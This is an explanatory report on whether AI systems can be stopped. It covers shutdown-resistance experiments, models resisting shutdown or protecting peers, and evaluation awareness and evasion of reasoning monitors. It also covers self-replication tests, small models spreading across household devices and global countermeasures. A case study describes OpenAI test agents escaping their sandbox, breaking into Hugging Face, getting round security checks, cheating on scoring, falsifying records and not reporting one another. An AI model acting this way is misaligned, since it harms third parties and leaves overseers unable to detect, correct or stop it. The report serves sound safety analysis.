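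Developers use AI models to monitor other AI models because agents produce far more activity than people can read. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a monitor could understate faults and make them less likely to be detected. Potter and colleagues warn that monitors may be less likely to report failures or recommend a shutdown. A developer could test for this by giving its monitor known faults and comparing its reports when a report would lead to a shutdown with its reports when it would not.

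### Whether the results extend to catastrophes

Thorstad gives four reasons to doubt that such experiments show much about resistance during an existential catastrophe, all directed at the Palisade study.

His most important reason is that a model causes no significant harm by continuing to work on maths problems, so the test can't show what it would do if continuing were disastrous. This is a sound objection to extrapolating from the test to human extinction, but like his argument about agents' goals, it has less force for smaller harms. The blackmail scenario did involve deliberate harm to a person, though the person was fictional and the harm was far short of a catastrophe.

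He also cautions against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. That was reasonable for Palisade's test alone, but different teams ran the blackmail and peer-preservation studies, using different tasks. All three studies share a weakness, though, because they rely on invented situations. If models tend to treat such situations as puzzles, more studies of the same type would not remove the error.

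Thorstad then argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, one of thirteen models, and that the other models' results might count as evidence against widespread resistance. This fits the results when the instruction to allow a shutdown was in the user's message, but it fits poorly with the results when the instruction was in the system prompt. In the system-prompt tests, Palisade found that o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of runs, and BlueDot's participant saw something similar. Without any instruction to allow a shutdown, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

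His remaining reason is DeepMind's finding that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. He adds that the resistance also disappeared when the researchers gave the models a reason for the shutdown, which was to make way for a more capable system. That reads too much into the experiment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the replacement story to instructions that already produced full compliance, to see whether a greater threat would bring the resistance back. It did not, which is good news, but the result leaves open whether giving a reason helps. They also did not report testing Grok 4, the model that had proved hardest to instruct.

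None of these experiments gave a model reason to believe that continuing would be catastrophic, so the results do not show that a dangerous system would let itself be stopped either.

### Newer models that suspect a test

The Palisade and Anthropic studies tested models that are now old, and newer models have since replaced those in the peer-preservation study. More recent evidence comes from system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with new models. Some of it concerns related behaviour, such as whether a model stays within the limits of its test environment.

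In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, from June 2026, used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Getting round a barrier to finish a task differs from resisting shutdown, but it draws on the same tendency to which Palisade and DeepMind largely attribute their results. The twelvefold fall in about five months suggests that developers can reduce that tendency through training.

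The same release gives a reason to be careful with that conclusion. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript. The scores indicated that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

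Suspicion of a test could raise or lower the rate at which a model resists shutdown. A model may behave better when its reasoning identifies a possible test, in which case 3.1% understates the rate in real use. But Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to comply when its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was a puzzle to solve, so suspicion may have made its results worse. Until developers measure this effect, a change in these rates could reflect a change in the model's tendencies or in its ability to recognize a test.

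TheZvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding from OpenAI's newest system card that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. DeepMind's team relied on such reasoning to work out why Gemini was not complying. If the written reasoning of newer models is less informative, researchers will find it harder to tell a confused model from one that resists for some other reason.

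### What the experiments measure that withdrawals did not

Each product withdrawal happened only once, so nobody can find out whether Fable 5 would have behaved differently if Anthropic had warned it of the suspension and given it access to the routing controls. In an experiment, researchers can change one condition and run the test a thousand times. By doing this, they found that a single sentence could reduce Grok 4's resistance from 67% to 2%, and that Gemini complied without any special wording once it had finished its task.

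These experiments used artificial settings and mostly measured whether models tried to resist shutdown. A model that interferes with a script in a sandbox has shown that it will sometimes act against a shutdown, so developers can't assume that an agent with similar opportunities will be passive. But it has not had to get past a developer's staff, routing system and servers. The experiments therefore do little to show whether developers can stop any system or only passive ones. To test that, a developer would need to run a model in a secure copy of the developer's real infrastructure, give it tools and instructions to stay running, and have the developer's operators try to switch it off.

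## Stopping software that has copied itself elsewhere

A developer can cut off a hosted model even if the model has interfered with a script in a test sandbox. After self-exfiltration, cutting off the hosted model would stop only the original, and any copies on other people's computers would keep running. The nearest precedent is Galactica, because copies of it remained after Meta's demo ended.

How hard software is to stop depends less on how many machines run it than on who controls them. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) warns that a rogue system might be too widely distributed to turn off, and notes that Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres. But Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone within hours, even though several cloud companies also offered it. One copy on a stranger's computer would probably have been harder to stop than thousands of copies on servers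 whose owners cooperated with Anthropic.

### What a copy needs to keep running

To keep working, a copied model needs a complete set of weights, hardware with enough memory, a way to pay for that hardware or use it without paying, and continued access to it. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, a Romanian report on replication research, treats meeting these needs as the harder part of the problem. Cloud companies require accounts, payment and sometimes proof of identity, so a program can't get unlimited computing power just by signing up.

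The largest models need the most hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, fills 1,000 gigabytes (GB) at one byte per parameter. Many of the specialised chips that run such models, called accelerators, have 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least thirteen of them, before counting the working memory it uses to process text. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce the minimum to seven, usually with some loss of quality. If each accelerator cost $2 an hour to rent, thirteen would cost about $228,000 a year.

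Moving the files also takes time. At one gigabit per second, 1,000 GB takes more than two hours to transfer, so a developer that monitors or limits the data leaving its network has a chance to notice the theft and interrupt it.

Each of these needs gives somebody a way to stop the copy. A cloud company can close an account, a bank can block a payment, and an owner can disconnect a machine. But they have to know about the copy first, and they may have no arrangement for working together. Playtech also cautions that the bill would not always stop a copy, because a system might use computers it had broken into, and people who gave an agent money and permissions would remove some of the obstacles.

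### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

News reports use phrases such as "rogue AI" for events that pose very different problems for anyone trying to stop the system. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four types. A system breaks in when it gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, through technical means or trickery. It breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment meant to contain it. Full escape would leave the system running beyond its developer's control. The fourth type is insider infiltration, in which the danger comes from within an organisation.

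The table sets out what each type would mean for a developer trying to switch the system off.

| Activity | What the developer's switch would do | Known case by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Stop the model, though stolen data and programs left behind would remain | Yes |
| Breaking out | Stop the model, but not necessarily what it had started elsewhere | Yes |
| Full escape | Stop only the original | None publicly known |
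| Insider infiltration | Stop the model if staff found it and their controls still worked | None publicly known |

The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 involved both breaking out and breaking in. In October, Sourbut still described full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian report relaying TechCrunch's coverage, says that engineers have so far contained the incidents since Hugging Face by switching the models off. Switching them off would not have been enough if working copies had been running elsewhere. A copy that avoided attention might not appear in any news report, but thirteen or more accelerators are expensive to run and hard to hide for long.

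An agent can also cause trouble outside a test without breaking out. Scientific American describes 122 test runs in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, the institute counted 19 actions that went beyond the test's intended scope, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Agents contacted real people with malicious files, and some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Operators who ended one of those runs would also have had to find and close the accounts, or a later agent could have used them to continue what the first one had started.

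Albeu also reports a suggestion by Matthew Gray, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an AI company than on the open internet. The company's servers are already set up to run powerful models, so a copy there would not have to find or pay for hardware. The company could stop this copy more easily than one that had escaped, because its staff would control the machines and could, as a last resort, stop everything running on them. But they would first have to notice the copy, which would be harder among the many legitimate ones.

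### Tests of self-replication

AISI uses RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations it published in 2025, to track whether models could copy themselves elsewhere. The evaluations cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. A model might have to pass a financial service's identity checks, or buy computing time from a cloud provider.

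According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these self-replication evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They did best on simplified versions of the early stages, such as getting money and computing power. They still struggled to copy a model onto the machines they had obtained and to keep access to them, and AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted.

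These success rates are for separate tasks, whereas a real replication would have to complete a whole sequence without anyone stopping it. Suppose there are four stages, and a model has a 60% chance of completing each one if it has completed the others before it. It would complete all four only 13% of the time, but if it could try ten times without getting caught, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Detecting failed attempts would therefore help defenders a lot, and a test that allows one attempt at a time does little to measure how well defenders would do this.

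AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that a model with a perfect RepliBench score might still be unable to replicate in the real world, or might never try. RepliBench tests some of the skills a model would need to escape, while the experiments on shutdown resistance measured something closer to whether it would use them. Nobody can multiply the two sets of results to get a probability of escape.

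More recent tests have combined the stages. In May 2026, Palisade Research, which also ran the shutdown tests with maths problems, reported that Alibaba's Qwen model had completed the full process of copying itself in a laboratory. Albeu reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an 81% success rate on the same task, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4. The working copies ran on deliberately vulnerable servers, and Playtech notes that a copy could then repeat the process against another target.

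The jump from 6% to 81% suggests that copying a model onto a poorly protected server will soon be routine for the best agents, if it isn't already. It is much weaker evidence about whether a hosted model could escape from its developer. A model that answers requests on Anthropic's servers doesn't normally have access to its own weights, and Anthropic presumably protects them better than the owners of a vulnerable server protect theirs. The experiment also didn't test whether a copy could stay active for a long time on the open internet.

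### Malware as a closer comparison

Product rollbacks are a poor guide to removing copies from other people's computers. Malware is a better guide, because security teams have been trying for decades to remove this harmful software from computers whose owners never agreed to run it.

Conficker, a well-known example of long-lasting malware, was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and spread to millions of Windows machines. A month earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited, but many owners had not installed it. Infected machines regularly checked a changing list of web addresses for new instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers blocked or registered those addresses, which largely cut the worm's makers off from the machines.

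The coalition's action did not remove the worm. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later, although the attackers had long since abandoned them. The paper also found no visible benefit from the national centres that some countries had set up to help people clean their computers.

Emotet had a more obvious point of attack, the servers that criminals used to direct it. They used Emotet to gain access to computers and install other malware on them. In January 2021, Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced that authorities in eight countries had taken control of the servers. The police then used them to send infected machines an update that removed Emotet in April. By November, security researchers were seeing a new version of Emotet, which its operators were rebuilding with help from another criminal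 network, TrickBot.

The police operation successfully put Emotet out of action for about ten months, but Emotet relied on central servers. A model that copied its own weights from machine to machine would not need any, so the police might have nothing to seize and no channel for sending a removal program.

Blocking communications would also achieve less against an AI system than it did against Conficker. Most of the Conficker machines that were cut off did little harm because they never received instructions. A copy of an agent that was cut off could continue with whatever task it already had. However, Emotet recovered because people rebuilt it, and an AI system without human helpers would have to recover on its own.

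Conficker and Emotet became famous partly because they lasted or came back, while many other worms have died out. They are not a random sample of malware, just as Tay and GPT-4o are not a random sample of AI systems. They show that copies can survive a competent and well-resourced attempt to remove them, but not how often that happens. Defenders still greatly reduced the harm, even though the malware persisted.

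Replication also makes partial success much less valuable. Suppose a system has 133,000 copies, their number doubles every three days, and defenders remove 90% of them in one operation. The remaining 13,300 would grow back to 133,000 in about ten days, unless the computers' owners had also blocked the route the copies had used to get in. In a rollback, by contrast, a developer that had switched off 90% of its servers would only have the other 10% left to switch off.

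### How far size protects defenders

The obvious objection to comparing an escaped AI model with malware is that the model is far larger. Ordinary malware often takes up a few megabytes or less, so a trillion-parameter model is hundreds of thousands of times as big. It would not fit on an ordinary laptop, and the laptop's owner would notice an attempt to copy it there. On this view, only a limited number of data centres could run an escaped copy of a leading model, and investigators could check them.

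This objection is strong for today's leading models and weaker for small ones. It hardly applies to an agent that leaves the model on somebody else's server.

#### Models small enough for household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as unbranded television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got itself or another copy of a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

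Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that each television box had only 1 to 4 GB of memory, so a 26-billion-parameter model from Google had to run across fifteen boxes at once. Setting up the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours, and setting up the larger one took 71 to 150 hours.

Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in a simplified test that used imitation devices and omitted some of the security steps. Anthropic has not publicly demonstrated a model spreading by itself among real household devices.

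Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match the level of GLM-5.2, which passed a simplified test, by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They say that replicators built on small models "may be possible soon after". Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported this less cautiously, as a forecast that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026.

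Such a network would have modest computing power. Anthropic estimated that a network about the size of Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model. According to Centrum.cz, all of them together would have at most the computing power of about 40 Nvidia H100 accelerators. That is about three times the minimum hardware for one trillion-parameter model, but it would be spread over homes around the world and connected by slow links.

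The software would also spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. Going from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings, or roughly seven weeks if each takes three days. At that rate there would be only about 25 copies after two weeks, so defenders who spotted the spread early would have a much easier task.

However, slowness may not help much if nobody is looking. Centrum.cz reports that millions of cheap television boxes already relay other people's internet traffic without their owners knowing. Mirai, which spread through household devices in 2016, tried default passwords and used attacks prepared in advance for a limited range of equipment. A model could work out how to use a device it had never encountered, so blocking one method would be less likely to stop it. In June 2026, academic researchers described a worm that plans its attack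 for each machine, though they ran it only on an isolated network.

If a small model did spread in this way, the immediate danger would come from a weak system that is hard to remove. People who fear a catastrophe mostly have in mind a very capable system, and for now such systems need hardware that is much easier to locate. This protection will weaken if developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models. It also depends on nobody combining a small program on a household device with a powerful model elsewhere.

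#### A small program that uses other people's models

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that an agent's control program, often called a harness, needs only about 20 to 30 lines of code and can run almost anywhere on the internet, often on several computers. If OpenAI cut off the harness, he said, it could send the same task to Anthropic, then to Amazon or Google, and finally to a Chinese company. Another model could then continue the work.

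A program like that could be as small as ordinary malware and still have the abilities of the largest models, because the weights could stay on the developer's servers. The developer could withdraw the model exactly as it does in a product rollback, but the agent would lose only one supplier.

Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee that a kill switch works. A guarantee is a very high standard, though, and a program that relies on hosted models has weaknesses that a self-contained copy doesn't. It needs an account with each model provider and usually a way to pay. Each provider can see its requests, refuse them, close the account and warn the others. Developers have shown many times that they can control who uses their hosted models, so the record of withdrawals is more relevant here than to escaped weights.

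Every provider would have to act, because the agent could continue if even one failed to block it. If five providers each had an independent 90% chance of recognising and blocking the agent, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, an order to suspend the agent's account at one American company would not affect a foreign company. The agent could also use a model with freely available weights, running on a computer that no provider oversees.

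Nguyen also goes too far when he argues that a model without its harness has no personality and therefore can't be rogue. Palisade's shutdown tests showed that models can behave very differently when given the same task. An agent that switches to another supplier's model keeps its instructions and its log of past steps, but it may not behave the same way. The new model might refuse the task, ask a person for permission or do the work badly.

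To stop an agent of this kind, operators would have to find and remove every running copy of its control program and cut off its access to models at the same time. If they closed only its current account, it could move to another, and a copy they didn't know about could continue with the accounts it already had.

### Options against copies around the world

Any plausible response would start with local measures. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping a system in one building or data centre "could be trivially easy", for example by cutting the power or blocking its internet access. His research concerns the options that would remain if local measures failed.

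*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an extreme scenario in which an AI system has spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance, and is an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. It examines technical measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, and excludes local measures and diplomacy.

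#### Nuclear explosions above the atmosphere

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power networks on the ground. Vermeer estimates that the strongest fields would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

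Even then, nobody knows how many computers would fail. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The attack might therefore spare some of the machines running the AI system while destroying the power and communications that people needed to fight the system. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the attack may not be viable, and that cutting power to particular data centres would probably be better wherever someone could identify them.

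#### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet could slow the system's spread and keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that routes traffic between large networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the main junctions and undersea cables.

The internet's address directory might be the most practical target, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level are headquartered in the United States. But many computers keep local copies of the directory, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. The directory exists mainly for people's convenience, and a capable AI system could perhaps use the numerical addresses directly. Disrupting the routes between networks would require controlling nearly all of the world's largest network companies, most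 of which are probably outside the United States.

Physically disconnecting networks would be more robust but much harder. More than 1,000 active exchange points connect networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the busiest 10 or 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but private lines and satellites would keep working.

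All of these measures would seriously damage finance, public safety and other services that depend on the internet. They would also only contain the system, so people would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise that work without the internet.

#### Sending other AI systems after it

Vermeer's third option is to release software that competes with the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would spread widely and use up the computing power the system needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

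He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they remain highly speculative. To compete with an adaptable opponent, a hunter might need the same independence that made the original dangerous, and its makers could lose control of it too. Restricting it would make it safer but perhaps too weak. The hunter would have a significant advantage in computing power if defenders still controlled the data centres. Governments and companies could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to use whatever it could find.

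#### Preparation before an escape

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against a rogue AI system that has already spread globally. He recommends agreeing in advance with other governments and companies on rapid local and national responses, and stresses that prevention matters most because there may be no way to stop such a system once it has spread. His analysis is preliminary and assumes a very capable opponent. It gives little reason to think that a few copies of a less capable system would be unstoppable, but it does suggest that turning off the internet is a poor fallback.

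Gruetzemacher (2026), who had reviewed Vermeer's paper, found very little research on what to do after an AI system starts operating outside human control. He proposes treating this like other emergencies, with plans to contain and neutralise the system, and infrastructure and institutions that can withstand the damage in the meantime.

A RAND exercise suggests that those plans would have to include a way to identify who or what is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* describes the exercise, in which participants played senior US officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to establish who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it knew which company to write to. An escaped copy might be running on computers in a dozen countries, with no sign of which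 developer had trained it or whether a person was directing it.

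## The July 2026 OpenAI incident as a case of stopping agents

In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face had to stop an attack without knowing who was behind it. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could stop the agents because their models ran on its servers, but it took more than a week to learn that it needed to stop them.

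*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the incident the first real-world loss of control over an AI system. Much of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside researchers also spent six days at OpenAI on an independent investigation. Two were from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Their remit covered events only up to 13 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack, so they did not check OpenAI's account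 of how it later stopped the agents.

### Early signs and missed chances

The table combines dates from OpenAI, Hugging Face and CyberScoop, a news site that covers computer security.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents' activity during a test, but OpenAI let the run continue |
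| 4–7 July | Agents overloaded an internal service; OpenAI took it offline, removed their access and then resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regained internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | An alert prompted OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |
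| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role |

OpenAI could have stopped the activity well before the attack. It concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals. The people leading the response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

In early July OpenAI interrupted the agents' activity without understanding it. Staff rebuilt one service to deal with what looked like a security fault, and happened to erase the agents' messages. About a day after staff restarted the tests, the agents were communicating again by a different route. Microsoft had also failed to keep Tay offline after withdrawing it, but Tay played no part in its return, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way around the new restrictions.

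### How the attack on Hugging Face ended

At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that some external process killed them unexpectedly, because so many stopped together and none had been discussing when their computing budget would run out. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so whatever ended these runs was presumably not an attempt to stop the attack.

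On 13 July, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems and got Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a customer's application that they had been using as a base. The agents that noticed did little in response. One attributed the errors to maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that a stolen access token no longer worked.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face had used AI to spot the intrusion, but when it tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights,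 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A defender without such a model ready would have lost time while the agents were still active.

Hugging Face could end the attack on its own systems but could not stop the agents, because it did not run them or know who did. From 13 to 19 July, agents returned to OpenAI's internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. They were still running when OpenAI finally acted.

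### OpenAI's shutdown of the agents

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual use of internal accounts, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says staff stopped the active runs of the test shortly after they began investigating, and started disabling the test everywhere. In the first hours of 20 July, they ended six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had set up. Later that day, they blocked the test from running at all and initially cut off all outgoing connections from the environment where it had run.

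Stopping the test took less time than stopping the internal research prototype that had driven most of the attack. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the prototype's family of models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the prototype and other models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

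OpenAI had apparently missed this checkpoint, even though it controlled the machines, had executives following the response and had spent ten days looking. It does not suggest that the model had put the checkpoint there. Listing everything that needs stopping is evidently hard even inside one company.

OpenAI kept the prototype, but Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect the availability of its products. OpenAI could therefore stop the test agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol without withdrawing the model from customers.

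### Damage and clean-up outside OpenAI

By the time OpenAI stopped its agents, Hugging Face had already fixed the flaws that let them in, rebuilt its compromised machines, replaced stolen credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It had also hired outside investigators, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

The agents had taken limited internal data and some private code. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected to the test and a similar one. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that other people download. Tampering would have been far more serious because it could have spread the damage to Hugging Face's users.

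Other companies' customers were affected too. The agents stored stolen credentials and attack files in a user's account on a storage service that OpenAI has not named, and OpenAI had to have the publicly accessible files removed. OpenAI found no evidence of further effects on that service, and Modal said its platform was not compromised. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Shutting down a model would not retrieve any data that other people had already downloaded from that dataset.

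### Comparison with a product rollback

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is the most useful comparison because the company was also in charge of the response to the July 2026 incident. The table uses the five properties from the earlier comparison of withdrawals.

| Property | GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Agents under test, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passive or agentic | Passive | Agentic; evaded automated security checks |
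| Where it ran | OpenAI's service | OpenAI's research servers, with bases on other companies' systems |
| Stakes | Risks to mental health among very many users | Intrusion into a real company, with limited data taken |
| Who decided | OpenAI | Hugging Face for its own systems; OpenAI for the tests and models |
| Time to stop | About 24 hours, starting three days after full release | Hugging Face shut agents out by 13 July; OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and shut down the last known checkpoint on 29 July |

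GPT-4o's users could see its flattery and complain to OpenAI, but the agents' activity was visible mainly in the logs of a research system and in the systems of a victim that did not know whom to contact. OpenAI had less reason to hesitate in July, since the prototype had no customers and needed no replacement, but it still took longer to finish stopping everything than it had taken to roll back GPT-4o.

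### Whether the agents acted to avoid being stopped

The agents were trying to pass a test of hacking ability, and many of their tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had obtained it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

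Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote about evading automated security checks at both companies, usually because a check blocked their next step. They found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to avoid detection by people, such as harmless-sounding labels on malicious material submitted to Hugging Face. About 7% of the transcripts they studied contained falsified records of what an agent had done. All the cases they noticed were small trials, apparently meant to deceive the scoring system, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Falsified records might also mislead staff who relied on them to decide whether to stop an agent, even if the agent had falsified them for another reason.

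These findings are less certain than the numbers make them seem. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search most of it. They acknowledge that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had lied.

Evading a security check is adversarial to some extent, because the check might have led someone to end the run. There is much less evidence that the agents resisted shutdown itself. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the others cheat. One agent received permission for such an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath", and decided to go ahead.

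That willingness is only partly reassuring. The agent that started the main message board had a limited budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more computing time. The newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. After that, ending the first agent's run would have achieved little, because another agent had taken over its project. To stop the activity for good, OpenAI had to end the runs and remove both the shared notes and the accounts the agents had created.

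LB.ua's *Програма від OpenAI вирвалася з-під контролю* (2026), a Ukrainian report, relays a claim by Reuters' unnamed sources that the system had earlier left instructions for future versions on getting round internal restrictions and had switched off monitoring. If the claim about monitoring is accurate, it is the clearest act against oversight in the incident. OpenAI's August account does not mention it, and says that the monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests in the first place.

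There is no evidence that the agents knew a shutdown was coming, either on 12 July or when OpenAI acted a week later. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to obstruct its response. Like OpenAI's pause of its long-running model, the incident does not show what agents would do if they had a warning and a way to interfere.

The agents did not help people stop the attack either. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human or otherwise reporting the misconduct, but none that did so. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, but more than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. A developer that counts on its agents to report one another should take this evidence as seriously as the experiments in which models protected their peers.

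### Two readings of the same shutdown

The events after the alert on 19 July are some evidence that shutdown would work. OpenAI began stopping the tests before it knew that another company was involved. By then the agents had broken through barriers at two companies and had administrator access to a research cluster, yet no account describes them preventing OpenAI from stopping them. This is better evidence than the withdrawal of a chatbot, because these agents had shown that they could get past technical obstacles. It still covers only hosted models, since nobody has reported self-exfiltration.

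Critics can point to the preceding week. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents gained administrator access across several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the intrusion began and concerned OpenAI's own systems. On 17 July, after reading about the attack, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected.

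OpenAI and Hugging Face realised on 20 July that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If the agents had used different credentials or hidden that name, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

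Both readings are right, but about different steps. Once OpenAI had decided to act, its staff could carry out the decision, apart from the checkpoint they overlooked. Detection came too late to protect Hugging Face, and on 27 June OpenAI had an alert but decided to let the run continue. Nobody could have foreseen either problem from the record of product withdrawals, because it contains only faults that somebody found and acted on.

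The outcome also depended on an operator that was willing to stop its agents. Schneier on Security predicts an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face could still have locked out agents whose operator would not stop them, but those agents might have kept looking for another way in. The harm was limited partly because these agents were only looking for information about a test. Booth points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

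### New rules and official advice

By 26 August, OpenAI was writing clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

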